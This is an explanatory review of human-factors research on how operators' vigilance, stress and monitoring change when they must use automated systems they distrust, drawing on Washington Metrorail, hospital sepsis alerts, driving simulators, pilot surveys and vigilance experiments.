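# How being made to use distrusted automation affects operators' vigilance and stress

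## Automation, trust and sustained attention: the background

Automation is technology that does a task a person would otherwise do, such as driving a train or watching a patient's vital signs. Most automated systems still have an operator, who works with or supervises the system and is responsible for the result. Some operators distrust their system but are not allowed to refuse it or switch it off. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, offer two opposing accounts of how this affects the operator's attention. In one, the operator becomes stressed, makes less effort and misses things. In the other, distrust keeps the operator alert.

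Nurses at a Kaiser Permanente hospital in Modesto, California, receive alerts from a central monitoring team. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse there, estimates in Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* (early 2026) that about half of the alerts are false and says colleagues have trouble trusting them. Hospital policy still requires bedside staff to evaluate every alert, which takes nurses away from patients they already know to be at high risk. Kaiser Permanente replied that it tests its AI monitoring tools rigorously and that care teams still make the decisions.

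### From acting to monitoring

Automatic operation takes away most of a train driver's work. On the Washington Metrorail in the 1990s, a control system set each train's acceleration, speed and braking while the driver mainly watched, according to *Collision of Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Train T-111 with Standing Train* (1996), a report by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. The engineer Thomas Sheridan had described this change in 1970 as a shift from active to supervisory control. The National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review of research on monitoring, identifies supervisory work in factories, air traffic control, nuclear plants and hospitals. In these settings, instruments do the detecting while all goes well, and the operator's attention matters when they malfunction or something unusual happens.

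Much of the vocabulary for this relationship comes from a 1997 paper by Parasuraman and Riley, who distinguished four categories:

- *Use* is the voluntary switching on or off of automation by the operator.
- *Misuse* is overreliance, which can lead operators to monitor poorly or to make biased decisions.
- *Disuse* is the neglect of automation that could help.
- *Abuse* is something designers and managers do. They automate a function without due regard for the effect on human performance, and the operator's job becomes whatever the machine leaves over.

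Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, give a case of misuse and a case of disuse. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In the case of disuse, operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit of the automation.

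People who distrust automation usually stop using it. Parasuraman and Riley name false alarms as the common cause of this disuse, since a person who has responded to too many mutes the alarm or stops going. But disuse requires a choice. *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (2002) attributes both misuse and disuse to bad decisions by people who could either rely on the automation or do the work by other means, an option that a nurse who must evaluate every alert does not have.

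Compelled use does not fit neatly into Parasuraman and Riley's four categories of use, misuse, disuse and abuse. It is not "use" in their sense, because that is voluntary. It prevents operators from openly refusing to use the system, although a nurse can still evaluate an alert with only a brief glance. It is closest to abuse, but a mandate need not be abusive. A rule against switching a system off may prevent accidents if the system outperforms its operators and their distrust is mistaken.

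### What makes use compulsory

The most obvious way to make operators use automation is to require it by rule. In November 1995, a notice barred Washington's train controllers from letting drivers switch to manual mode except in an emergency, whatever the weather. On 6 January 1996, snow made the tracks slippery and trains began to slide past their platforms. One controller told investigators that he had asked his superintendent several times to allow manual driving, and that the superintendent had refused each time. The superintendent did not recall the requests but said he would have refused them. Later that evening, train T-111 ran through Shady Grove station and hit a standing train, killing the driver of T-111.

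Operators can be more reluctant to break a rule when their employer could dismiss them for it. A second controller was worried about T-111's speed but did not think the situation was the kind of emergency in which he could overrule the system and, as he put it, "put my job on the line". He also had the impression that the train was slowing as it should, so his conduct is better evidence that the rule constrained him than that distrust affected him. The NTSB included management's failure to let controllers use their own judgment among the probable causes of the collision. Drivers on the same line still need permission to leave automatic mode. In March 2025 a driver switched to manual without permission and moved the train without speed commands. WMSC (2026), the commission that oversees the railway's safety, listed the incident as an improper vehicle movement.

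Hospitals differ in how far they require nurses to act on automated alerts. Northern Light Health's *Possible Adult Sepsis Alerts* (2025), a hospital system's instruction sheet, requires a nurse who receives an alert for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, to notify a provider and document the notification. The nurse does not have to agree with the alert. Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI* describes a stricter arrangement. Melissa Beebe, an oncology nurse in Sacramento, was sure that a sepsis alert was wrong because the algorithm had not accounted for her patient's leukemia, but the hospital's rules required her to follow the sepsis protocol unless a physician approved an override.

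Compulsion can also come from the design of the system. In *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, Patton (2023) calls automation "static" when it is always present and "dynamic" when it can be turned on or off, typically by a person. Operators can ignore the output of a static system but cannot turn it off. A heavy workload may have a similar effect, even when no rule requires operators to use the automation and they can turn it off. Patton suggests that when a task becomes very hard, operators are almost forced to depend on the automation to keep their performance acceptable, whatever they think of it. This idea is plausible but not established, because the few studies available for comparison gave mixed results.

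### Trust, reliability and dependence

An automated system's reliability is the share of cases in which it is right. Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, here the automation, will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Dependence is how often the operator goes along with what the automation does or recommends. In Lee and See's model, operators' beliefs about a system shape their trust in it, that trust shapes their intention to depend on it, and they act on the intention only where circumstances allow.

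Lee and See define distrust as trust that falls short of the automation's actual capabilities. A broader definition is more useful for compelled use, where distrust is the operator's expectation that the automation will fail or mislead when it matters, whether or not that expectation is justified.

That expectation can differ widely from the system's reliability. Suppose a hospital ward's monitoring system checks 1,000 patient-hours, 10 of which contain a real emergency. It catches all 10 and also raises 10 false alarms. It is right in 990 cases out of 1,000, a reliability of 99%, but the nurses mostly see its 20 alerts, half of which are false. Parasuraman and Riley point out that alarms are often false because whoever set the threshold did not consider how rare the condition is. Trust and reliability can therefore differ, so an experimenter who lowers a system's reliability has not measured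 anyone's distrust.

Trust and dependence are also only weakly related. Patton averaged the correlations between them from earlier studies and got 0.15, with individual results ranging from −0.23 to 0.71, so differences in trust account for about 2% of the variation in dependence. In *The relationship of trust and dependence*, Patton and Wickens (2024) found in experiments on reliability that making a system more reliable raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised dependence.

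Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, found nearly the reverse. Eighty people judged whether a pattern of squares was more blue or more orange, then saw an automated aid's answer and could change their own. Over 300 trials, the aid's accuracy rose from 50% to 100% for half of them and fell from 100% to 50% for the other half. Dependence, measured as the share of disagreements in which people switched to the aid's answer, rose and fell with the aid's reliability, although the trend within each group was weak. Trust, which participants rated every ten trials, did not change detectably. The findings may conflict partly because of how trust was measured, since Holland and colleagues used a single question. Full questionnaires are not interchangeable either. Yamani, Long and colleagues (2024), in *Multilevel confirmatory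 factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs*, concluded that existing trust scales capture two different things.

Compulsion should further weaken the link between trust and reliance. Patton cites a theory by Kevin Hoff and Masooda Bashir that the two are less closely related when people have less freedom to decide. If a nurse must answer every alert, the hospital can learn little from its records about what the nurse thinks of the alerts. Some behaviour remains voluntary, however. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* separates compliance, which is accepting an alert or a recommendation, from reliance, which is leaving the automation to work alone. A hospital can enforce compliance, but it cannot easily stop a nurse from checking on a patient for whom the system has raised no alarm.

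### Vigilance and its decline

Vigilance, or sustained attention, means keeping attention on a task for long periods to detect rare signals. Its systematic study began in the Second World War with British airborne radar observers, who searched the Bay of Biscay for German submarines. Although they were well trained and had good reason to try hard, they missed more of the blips that indicated submarines the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked for research into the problem, and the psychologist Norman Mackworth built a laboratory version of the task, the Clock Test. A pointer moved round a dial in small, regular jumps, and the observer had to report the double jumps it made at rare and irregular moments. Accuracy fell by about 10 percent in the first half hour and then more gradually over the rest of a two-hour session.

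This fall in detection with time on the task is called the vigilance decrement, and the National Academies call it the most ubiquitous finding in the field. In many later experiments the decline was complete after 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15. Observers do worse on tasks where background events come quickly or at unpredictable intervals, because they cannot rest between events. In some experiments with very complex displays, detection declined little or not at all over several hours, but observers missed signals throughout, so steady performance can still be poor.

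### Separating poor detection from caution

An operator can miss a signal by failing to tell it from the background, or by noticing something but judging it too weak to report. Signal detection theory uses two proportions to separate these causes. The hit rate, H, is the share of signals the operator reports. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of non-signals the operator reports as signals (the operator's own false alarms, not the machine's).

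In its standard form the theory assumes that every event gives the observer some amount of evidence, and that this amount varies from one event to the next along a bell curve. Signals have a curve of the same width as non-signals but with a higher average. The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is the sensitivity, d'. The observer reports a signal whenever the evidence exceeds some cut-off. The position of that cut-off, counted from the midpoint between the averages, is the criterion, c. Both follow from H and F:

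d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

Here z turns a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.90) is about 1.28. A larger d' means that the observer tells signals from non-signals better. A c of zero means that the observer favors neither response, and a positive c means that the observer needs more evidence before reporting a signal.

In a hypothetical example, an operator inspects 100 faulty readings and 1,000 normal ones in the first hour of a shift, and the same numbers in the last hour. In the first hour, the operator correctly reports 90 of the faulty readings and wrongly reports 50 of the normal ones as faults. In the last hour, the operator reports 70 of the faulty readings and 20 of the normal ones.

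| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hour | 0.90 | 0.05 | 2.93 | 0.18 |
| Last hour | 0.70 | 0.02 | 2.58 | 0.76 |

Sensitivity (d') and the criterion both changed. If d' had stayed at 2.93 and only the criterion had risen, from 0.18 to 0.76, the hit rate would have dropped from 0.90 to 0.76. By this estimate, 14 of the 20 lost hits come from the stricter criterion and the other 6 from poorer sensitivity. When false alarms are few, a small change in their number can also noticeably shift the estimate of sensitivity. If the operator had wrongly reported 10 normal readings in the last hour instead of 20, d' would have been 2.85, and most of the apparent loss of sensitivity would have disappeared.

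Real vigilance studies often show this pattern. According to the National Academies' review, much of the decrement comes from a stricter criterion, perhaps because observers learn how rare the signals are, and true losses of sensitivity occur mainly in very demanding tasks. Researchers still dispute why detection declines. With distrusted automation, an operator who still looks but no longer thinks a report is worth making should show a higher c, whereas one who has stopped looking properly should show a lower d'.

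### Measuring stress and workload

Researchers mostly measure stress and effort with questionnaires. In the Dundee Stress State Questionnaire (DSSQ), people report how they feel at that moment, usually once before a task and once after it. The short version has 21 items and measures three dimensions: task engagement, which ranges from energy, motivation and alertness to tiredness and apathy; distress, which covers tension, low mood and lack of confidence; and worry, which covers intrusive and self-critical thoughts. A bored operator can lose engagement without becoming distressed.

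The NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published in 1988, measures how demanding a task felt. People rate the task's mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, and their own performance, effort and frustration, each from 0 to 100. Researchers often use the plain average as the overall workload score. A high score means the task felt demanding, which is not quite the same as stressful. The questionnaire has no questions about whether people trusted the automation or were free to refuse it.

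### Two predictions

The pessimistic account of distrusted automation is a causal chain. Operators lose the choice of whether to use a system because of a rule, an employer, the system's design or their workload. They expect the system to fail but cannot set it aside, and this distresses them. To cope, they disengage, withdrawing effort and attention while remaining at their posts. They then miss signals or fail to report them. Each step could fail separately. Operators may not mind the loss of choice much, or may feel distress and still work hard.

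On the rival account, distrust should improve attention. *How Can I Trust You?* describes drivers who trust an automated car as likely to leave the automation on and monitor the driving less. By the same reasoning, a driver who distrusts the car should watch it more closely, and Patton found a modest correlation of −0.31 between trust and visual monitoring, based on a handful of results. Being forced to use the system might even help, since a suspicious operator who cannot switch it off has good reason to watch it. Both accounts may hold at different times in the same shift, because checking takes effort and an operator who checks everything in the first hour may have given up by the sixth.

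## What happens to attention when choice is taken away

The pessimistic account begins with operators losing the choice of whether to use a system. Researchers can isolate the effect of that loss only by studying people who have no particular reason for distrust. Psychologists have mostly done this with vigilance tasks that involve no automation. These experiments can show whether people watch less well when someone else decides what they watch, but not how people respond to a machine they distrust.

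### Enforced monitoring

In almost every vigilance experiment, the experimenter decides what the observer watches and for how long. Hancock (2013), in *In Search of Vigilance*, argued that this compulsion explains much of the decline in detection. Although the decline is usually seen as a fall in observers' capacity to detect signals, Hancock thinks it more useful to see it as an appropriate adjustment by people who have to put up with poor conditions. He suggests calling it an "invigilant" increment instead of a vigilance decrement. On this view, it is reasonable to pay less and less attention to a screen on which almost nothing happens.

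Hancock calls the vigilance decrement iatrogenic, a medical term for an illness caused by treatment. In Hancock's view, designers of displays and work systems create the problem when they build a job out of watching, so they are responsible for fixing it and the operator is not to blame. Long vigils may also be stressful because someone else demands attention the observer would not otherwise give. If Hancock is right, compulsory monitoring should make operators miss signals even when they trust the system completely.

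The debate continued in the same journal, *American Psychologist*, with *Finding Vigilance Through Complex Explanations for Complex Phenomena* (2014). Hancock asks how far laboratories create the psychological processes they study. They cannot entirely create the vigilance decrement, since researchers have observed it in naturalistic settings as well as replicating it in hundreds of laboratory studies, according to *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*. But workplaces also compel people to monitor. The wartime radar observers whose lapses started this research were under orders, so their example shows that the decrement occurs outside the laboratory, but not that it occurs without compulsion.

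Researchers also dispute whether observers could keep watching if they wanted to. Neigel (2017), in *Beyond Compliance*, points out that Mackworth's observers in the Clock Test were Royal Air Force operators who knew the test was important, and their performance declined anyway. Neigel also ran four experiments on motivation and vigilance, with 398 participants, and concluded that the results mostly favored resource theory, in which watching uses up a limited mental supply. If attention runs out even in people who want to watch, being forced to watch cannot be the only cause. However, Mackworth assumed that his observers were motivated and did not measure it. Being motivated also doesn't mean being free to stop, since an airman could badly want to find submarines and still have no say in how long he sat at the screen.

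### Motivation without freedom

The psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed self-determination theory, which separates how much people want to do something from how free they feel in doing it. Szalma (2014) applied the theory to work with machines in *On the Application of Motivation Theory to Human Factors/Ergonomics*. Szalma complained that human factors researchers had mostly assumed that operators arrive motivated, or had left motivation to employers.

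According to self-determination theory, people have three basic psychological needs: autonomy (the experience of choice and of acting by one's own will), competence (dealing effectively with one's surroundings) and relatedness (supportive connection with other people). When someone else imposes a goal and leaves people little room to act by their own choice, they become more vulnerable to stress and fatigue and find the activity less satisfying. Szalma writes that researchers have observed this at work, in sport and in education, and more recently with technology.

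Few people would monitor alarms for pleasure, so the theory's account of extrinsic motivation matters more here than its account of enjoyment. Extrinsic motivation means doing something for the sake of a separate result. It has four forms, which run from least to most autonomous. A nurse who has to answer automated alerts could have any of them:

- *External regulation* depends on rewards and penalties from someone else. The nurse answers because the hospital disciplines staff who do not.
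- *Introjected regulation* depends on rewards and penalties that people apply to themselves. The nurse answers to avoid feeling ashamed.
- *Identified regulation* means that the person values the activity as a way to reach a goal of their own, although the requirement still comes from outside. The nurse answers because early treatment saves patients.
- *Integrated regulation* means that the goal has become part of the person's own values. The nurse would answer even if the hospital dropped the rule.

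The same rule can therefore take a lot of autonomy from one operator and very little from another. Distrust probably makes the difference larger. A nurse who thinks the alerts help patients can adopt the hospital's goal, but one who thinks they are mostly noise has less reason to do so and may answer them only to avoid the penalty. The theory gives some reason to expect that compulsion does more harm to operators who distrust a system than to those who trust it.

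An experiment published by Deci and three colleagues in 1994, which Szalma describes, suggests that autonomy matters in monitoring. Participants watched a video display for a small dot of light that appeared occasionally at random places. Some were given a meaningful reason for doing the task, some heard an acknowledgement that it was uninteresting, and some were given instructions that stressed choice and avoided words such as "should" and "must". Each of these made motivation more autonomous, as measured by how long participants kept at the task in a free period and by their ratings of choice, usefulness and interest. Deci and colleagues did not report how well participants detected the dots, so the experiment supports a link from autonomy to motivation but does not show whether autonomy improves detection.

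The link between motivation and detection is less straightforward, because outside pressure can improve vigilance. Dember, Galinsky and Warm (1992), in *The role of choice in vigilance performance*, list earlier experiments in which observers did better when they could earn money or course credit. In another, from 1975, observers did better when they knew someone was supervising them, whether from inside the room, by closed-circuit television or through a one-way window. Szalma lists surveillance among the conditions that frustrate the need for autonomy. An observer may therefore feel less free and still detect more signals, at least for the length of an experiment.

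### Experiments that offered a choice

Dember and colleagues knew of no earlier study that had varied choice in a vigilance task. They had 80 students watch a bar of light that flashed every 1.5 seconds for 50 minutes. Most flashes lasted about 250 milliseconds, but one in 40 was shorter, and the students pressed the space bar when they saw a short one. The short flashes lasted 200 milliseconds in the hard version and 125 milliseconds in the easy version.

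Half of the students heard about both versions and could say which they wanted. The other half received ordinary instructions that did not mention a second version. The experimenters assigned the versions at random, regardless of preference.

Both groups detected fewer signals as time passed, but the decline was considerably smaller among students who thought they had chosen. Averaged over the whole session, the two groups' detection rates did not differ significantly.

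Dember and colleagues attributed the benefit to sensitivity rather than the criterion because choice had no significant effect on false alarms. That inference is uncertain because false alarms were rare. Suppose an observer detects 57% of signals and has a false-alarm rate of 1.5%. With the same sensitivity and a slightly looser criterion, detections could rise to 65% while false alarms rise only to about 2.4%. The experiment found a difference of 1.25 percentage points in false alarms between the easy and hard versions, so a 0.9-point difference would have been close to the limit of what it could detect.

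The random assignment also means that about half of the students who made a choice probably got the version they had not asked for. Most had asked for the easy version (18 of the 20 women and 10 of the 20 men). Many may not have noticed, because they had not tried the other version. The experiment therefore tested whether people watch better when they believe they have chosen. Dember and colleagues did not report separate results for the students who got the version they chose.

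Later experiments found weaker effects. In *The Effect Of Perceived Choice On Performance, Workload, And Stress*, Isard and Szalma (2015) used a task in which the observer seems to move through a scene in first person. Perceived choice of difficulty was associated with only marginal reductions in false alarms and frustration, and its effect on how physically demanding the task felt depended on the difficulty. They described their hypotheses as partially supported, but time on task and event rate had the effects they expected from earlier research.

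Another way to give observers some control is to let them decide how long to rest. In *'I need a break'*, Waldfogle, Garibaldi and colleagues (2021) compared three groups on a vigilance task. People in the first group chose the length of their break. Each person in the second group, a yoked control, got a break of the same length as one chosen by someone in the first. The third group had no break. Yoking ensured that the first two groups got the same amount of rest and differed only in who decided on it.

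In all three groups, detection, task engagement and worry fell over the session, and distress rose. But people who had chosen their break had a stricter criterion and raised fewer false alarms than people who had the same break without choosing it. This fits poorly with the idea that compulsion makes people give up on reporting. If people without a choice had stopped bothering to respond, they should have had the stricter criterion. They may instead have responded more carelessly, which in a workplace would produce unnecessary interventions rather than missed faults.

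### Being refused

Never being offered a choice is different from making one and having it refused. Szalma and Hancock (2006), in *Performance, Workload, And Stress In Vigilance*, tested these conditions separately. They asked observers to choose between an easy and a hard version of a vigilance task, which differed in how quickly events appeared, then randomly assigned them to the version they preferred or the other one. A comparison group was given no choice.

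Observers who got the version they wanted detected more signals, while those who got the other version performed worse than observers who had never had a choice. Both effects were stronger when events came slowly. If the finding is right, asking people what they want and ignoring the answer can be worse than not asking.

In the same experiment, observers who got their preferred version detected more signals but did not report less stress or a lower workload. Choice therefore seems to have affected their attention through something other than stress, perhaps commitment to the task. This result does not fit the pessimistic account, in which losing choice harms attention by causing distress.

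Szalma and Hancock's design has a weakness that is hard to avoid, because experimenters can assign tasks at random but not preferences. Among observers doing the slow version, those denied their choice had wanted the fast version, while the others had wanted the slow one. People who prefer a fast task may find a slow one especially dull even if they were never refused a choice, so some of the difference may reflect who was in each group. Bailey's (2008) undergraduate thesis, *The effect of choice on performance of vigilance tasks*, repeated the comparison, but it is available only in print at the University of Central Florida's libraries, and its result has had little scrutiny.

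Overriding people's preferences does not always make them perform worse. In *Self-Detrimental Avoidance of Rest*, Schubert and Wang (2025) recruited low-income workers in South Africa for an online task modelled on air traffic control. Every two seconds, workers saw an image of two aircraft's paths and had to click unless the aircraft were going to collide. Only 20 of the 300 images in each ten-minute segment showed a collision, and workers earned the segment's bonus only if they missed no more than two collisions.

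After two segments, the workers said whether they would rather work through the third or take a break, and 81% wanted to work. Schubert and Wang granted the wishes of a random 5% and assigned the rest to work or rest by lottery. Among workers who had wanted to keep working, those who had to rest earned about 8.5% more over the remaining segments than those who worked, although the evidence was borderline (p = 0.059). The gain depends partly on how the workers were paid, because the last two segments had bonuses three times as large as the third's, and workers could earn a small payment for listening to a relaxation recording during the break. Across all the workers in the lottery, those who rested earned about as much from the task itself as those who did not, despite doing one fewer segment.

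Rest evidently helped these workers, so the experiment does not show that being overruled is harmless. It does allow a rough test, because if going against people's wishes is harmful in itself, a break should have helped more among workers who had asked for one than among those who had not. The estimated difference was in that direction, at £0.21 on average earnings of about £3.80. But only 149 of the workers in this comparison had asked for a break, and the estimate is too imprecise to show whether there was any difference. Schubert and Wang also told workers that a computer had assigned them at random, to limit frustration. People may accept a random assignment more easily than a manager's refusal.

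### Drivers who could choose automation

Unlike these experiments, *Fatigue and Voluntary Utilization of Automation in Simulated Driving* (Neubauer, Matthews and colleagues, 2012) let drivers decide whether to use automation. Earlier studies had found that mandatory full automation causes passive fatigue, a loss of alertness from having little to do. Neubauer and colleagues thought drivers who controlled the automation themselves might feel more in charge and manage their fatigue better.

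Participants drove a simulator for 35 minutes in monotonous conditions. Some could turn on full automation for five minutes at a time whenever they wanted, and the others drove without it. Nobody had automation during the last five minutes, when drivers had to react to an emergency.

Having the option to use automation relieved neither fatigue nor stress. Drivers who used it became more distressed, especially those who were prone to fatigue. In the emergency, drivers who had the option were slower to start steering than drivers who had never had it. Neubauer and colleagues suggest that optional automation may be distracting. If so, the choice itself would be a burden, because a driver who can turn the automation on has to keep deciding whether to do so. Szalma similarly warns that designs with too many options can demand more thought than people can spare.

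The steering finding is more secure than the distress finding. The experimenters decided who was offered automation, so the steering of drivers who had the option can be fairly compared with that of drivers who did not. But drivers with the option chose whether to use it. Matthews later gave the numbers as 44 users and 49 non-users in the presentation *Accounting for Fatigue in Systems Design and Operations*. Drivers who were already tired before the drive were more likely to become users. Their distress may have risen more because they were tired and the road was boring, and it might have risen just as much without the automation. Comparing each driver's distress before and after the drive accounts for differences in where they started, but not for differences in how quickly tired and rested people become distressed.

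Matthews suggests there may be a vicious cycle in which fatigue leads drivers to turn on automation, which then leaves them in a worse state. The results are compatible with this, but only an experiment that assigned tired drivers to drive with or without automation could show that automation makes their state worse.

Neubauer and colleagues concluded that optional automation appears to pose the same dangers to engagement and alertness as automation that someone else starts. Their experiment had no group with compulsory automation, so they based this conclusion on a comparison with earlier studies. A direct test could use the yoked design that Waldfogle and colleagues used for breaks. Each driver in a compulsory group would have the automation turned on whenever a partner had chosen to use it, so any difference between the partners would come from having the choice.

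Even without that test, the experiment suggests that some of the harm people blame on being forced to use automation comes from the automation itself. A driver with nothing to do may lose alertness whether or not they chose to stop driving. A hospital or railway that made an automated system optional might therefore see little improvement in the attention of staff who kept using it.

### What compulsion does on its own

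Compulsion alone probably has a small effect on attention, and the evidence does not show that it reliably raises stress. Detection declined whether or not people had a choice, which suggests that enforcement is not the main cause of the vigilance decrement. Hancock could fairly reply that none of the experiments removed enforcement. Dember and colleagues' students chose between two boring tasks, and Waldfogle and colleagues' participants chose how long to rest before returning to one. Nobody could stop monitoring and do something more useful, as an operator with an off switch can.

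The experiments may also underestimate the benefits of real autonomy. In several of them, participants only believed they had a choice, and Szalma argues that the perception of autonomy is necessary but not sufficient for people to make a goal their own. The sessions were also short. A student who dislikes a task is done within the hour, while a nurse may work under the same alert policy for years and risk dismissal by ignoring it. Under those conditions, small laboratory effects could grow, or people could get used to having no choice and stop minding. Experiments this short cannot show which is more likely.

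Being refused a choice seems to do more harm than never being offered one, although the evidence for this comes mainly from Szalma and Hancock. The distinction matters in practice because both situations occur in workplaces. A nurse who joins a ward where the alert system has always been compulsory may never consider that it could have been optional. The Washington train controller who wanted manual driving said he had asked for it and been refused.

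Operators who are content with a system lose little from a rule against switching it off, because they would have left it on anyway. Operators who expect it to fail have a reason to want it off, so the rule is more likely to stop them from doing something they want to do. Their experience is then closer to that of Szalma and Hancock's observers who asked for one task and got the other than to that of observers who were never asked.

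## How distrust changes what operators watch and check

Operators who distrust a system they are not allowed to switch off can still watch it closely. The rival account of distrusted automation depends on this claim, which most studies of trust and monitoring support. People who trust a machine less tend to look more often or for longer at it or at what it controls. It is harder to establish whether they then catch more errors. Watching takes time that operators also need for other work, and they have more to correct when the system is often wrong.

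### Trust and monitoring

In their classic study, *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention*, Muir and Moray (1996) had people run a simulated milk pasteurization plant. The operators could control a pump by hand or leave it on automatic, and the researchers gave the pump various faults. The less the operators trusted the automation, the more they monitored it.

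The original sample was only six male engineering students, according to *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (Lee, 2020). Lee repeated the task with two groups of 12 students, and *Revisiting human-machine trust* (Lee, Yamani and colleagues, 2021) also reported a replication. These later experiments contradicted Muir and Moray's account of how trust develops. But they concentrated on that question, so the monitoring result needs support from other studies.

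Muir and Moray's operators could also avoid the automation, and they preferred to do the job by hand when they distrusted it. According to Lee's comparison of the experiments, they used the automatic mode only about 12% of the time. Muir and Moray's experiment therefore shows a link between distrust and monitoring among people who could choose manual control instead.

Operators did not always distrust the equipment whose faults did the most harm. Muir and Moray found that any sign of incompetence lowered trust, even one that had no effect on the plant's overall performance. In Lee's experiment, 12 engineering students lost trust in a pump with an erratic display. A pump that ran at a consistently wrong rate lowered their scores to 83.6, from 89.6 without that fault, but did not significantly affect their trust. An operator who watches most closely where trust is lowest may therefore miss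 a more harmful fault.

Eye-tracking studies of drivers support the link between distrust and watching. In *Keep Your Scanners Peeled*, Hergeth and colleagues (2016) tracked the gaze of 35 people who worked on a visually demanding task while a simulated car drove itself. Drivers who reported more trust monitored the driving less. The study tested whether gaze could be used to measure trust, which is appealing because, as Walker, Forster and colleagues (2023) point out in *Trust in automated vehicles*, researchers can observe only the behaviour that trust produces. But if researchers infer distrust from a driver's gaze, they cannot use the same gaze as evidence that distrust makes people watch. Hergeth and colleagues avoided this circularity by also asking the drivers how much they trusted the car.

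Manchon, Bueno and Navarro (2022), in *How the initial level of trust in automated driving impacts drivers' behaviour*, came closest to studying people forced to use automation they distrust. They gave 90 people a questionnaire about automated driving and selected the 20 who trusted it most and the 20 who trusted it least. Each then spent about half an hour in a simulated car that drove itself along a highway at 130 km/h. Participants could not take over the driving, because the experimenters wanted everyone to encounter the same events, but they could read, use a phone or play games on a tablet.

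The distrustful drivers watched the road 43.4% of the time, and the trustful drivers 28.3%. This difference was moderate (partial eta squared = 0.114), accounting for about 11% of the variation in looking time that other factors in the analysis did not explain. The analysis covered 38 people because two recordings had technical problems. These drivers came from the two ends of the scale, so drivers with more ordinary opinions would probably differ less. The groups also differed in gender, with 14 women among the 20 distrustful drivers and 6 among the 20 trustful ones.

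This result bears directly on compelled use, because people who could not take control and expected the car to do badly watched more. Since nobody in the experiment could take control, it does not show whether compulsion strengthened or weakened the effect of distrust. It also does not show whether the extra watching was useful, because the car made no errors for an alert driver to catch. The car dealt with both hazards, some roadworks and a slow truck, and a sound warned the driver five seconds before each one.

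The distrust also faded over the half hour. Trust rose by 0.77 points on a six-point scale in the distrustful group, compared with only 0.08 in the trustful group. Both groups glanced at the driving environment less often as time went on, and even the distrustful drivers spent half their time on other activities. People have less reason to keep watching a car that performs well. Operators whose system keeps making mistakes would have more reason to stay suspicious, though they would also have more mistakes to deal with.

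### Pilots who mistrust on purpose

Some professionals make a habit of distrusting automation. For *Trust but Verify*, Bhana (2010) surveyed 273 pilots, about 4.5% of those at a major US airline. Of the 105 who commented on automation in general, roughly 16% mentioned trust. One pilot treated the automation like a student pilot. Another never trusted it to level off at the selected altitude and said, "I assume it is going to fail."

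According to Bhana, deliberate mistrust makes a pilot pay more attention to monitoring the system, when the pilot might otherwise assume it is working and look elsewhere. Some pilots focused their suspicion on the automation's mode changes, which they knew to be a frequent source of errors. Others read each mode change aloud or asked the other pilot to confirm it. Focused suspicion takes less effort than watching everything all the time, but the pilot has to know when the system is likely to fail.

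Bhana's survey relied on pilots' accounts of their own habits and did not measure how many errors they caught. Pilots who think of themselves as vigilant may overestimate how well they monitor. The pilots surveyed could also fly without the automation. Over 85% said they flew by hand as much as weather and fatigue allowed, and one described disconnecting the autopilot when programming it became too much work. Flying by hand may have helped keep them alert.

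There is less evidence on how distrust affects operators' detection of failures than on how it affects their monitoring. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019) describes an earlier study in which people with more trust in automation monitored it less effectively. It also describes a study in which people caught more of an automated system's failures when the system was less reliable. That study varied reliability, so it did not test distrust directly. Its participants also caught fewer errors than people who did the task by hand, even when the automation was unreliable enough to make people wary.

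### What extra watching costs

Operators who spend time checking a machine have less time for everything else. In Manchon and colleagues' simulator this hardly mattered, because the distrustful drivers mainly gave up some reading and some radio. It can matter much more at work. A pilot studying the autopilot's display is not looking out of the window, and a nurse evaluating a doubtful alert is not with another patient. Distrust can therefore make an operator better at noticing the machine's errors but worse at noticing events the machine does not cover.

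People also tend to drop monitoring when they are busy. Bhana notes that reading and interpreting automated displays takes more conscious thought than flying by hand, which an experienced pilot does largely automatically. The more thought monitoring takes, the more likely a pilot is to drop it and assume the system is working correctly.

Researchers call it complacency when an operator monitors automation too little. Merritt and colleagues conclude from their review that other work can draw attention away from monitoring even when trust is low. In one experiment they describe, people with several tasks became more complacent when the automation was consistently reliable, but reliability made no difference to people with only one task.

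Merritt and colleagues also asked 475 people online how often they would monitor automation in imagined situations with a heavy workload. People with more favourable attitudes to monitoring said they would monitor more (the correlation between complacent attitudes and complacent answers had a magnitude of 0.42), and these attitudes were distinct from a general tendency to trust machines. Imagined behaviour is weak evidence about real behaviour, but an operator could plausibly distrust a system without thinking that watching it is the best use of a busy hour.

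Distrust causes a different kind of harm when operators are free to act on it. *How Automation Distrust Leads to Pilot Deaths* (Brill, Rupert and Swanberg, 2017) discusses a US Army Black Hawk helicopter that crashed in the Gulf of Mexico in fog and darkness in 2015, killing 11 people. The crew prepared the automatic hover but engaged it far too late. The paper presents this as an example of distrust, but the crew had lost track of where they were, which could explain the delay equally well. Its other example is a system that prevents F-16 fighters from flying into the ground. Pilots fiercely resisted the system, which had saved four aircraft by 2017. Requiring operators to use automation can prevent this kind of harm, but it cannot make them check the automation well.

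### False alarms and the cry-wolf effect

Many operators deal with automation mainly through its alarms. An alarm system usually gives them nothing to watch until it sounds, so they can only decide how seriously to take it. People who have met many false alarms often respond slowly to later alarms or ignore them, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. Here distrust makes operators respond less, and some of the alarms they neglect will be true.

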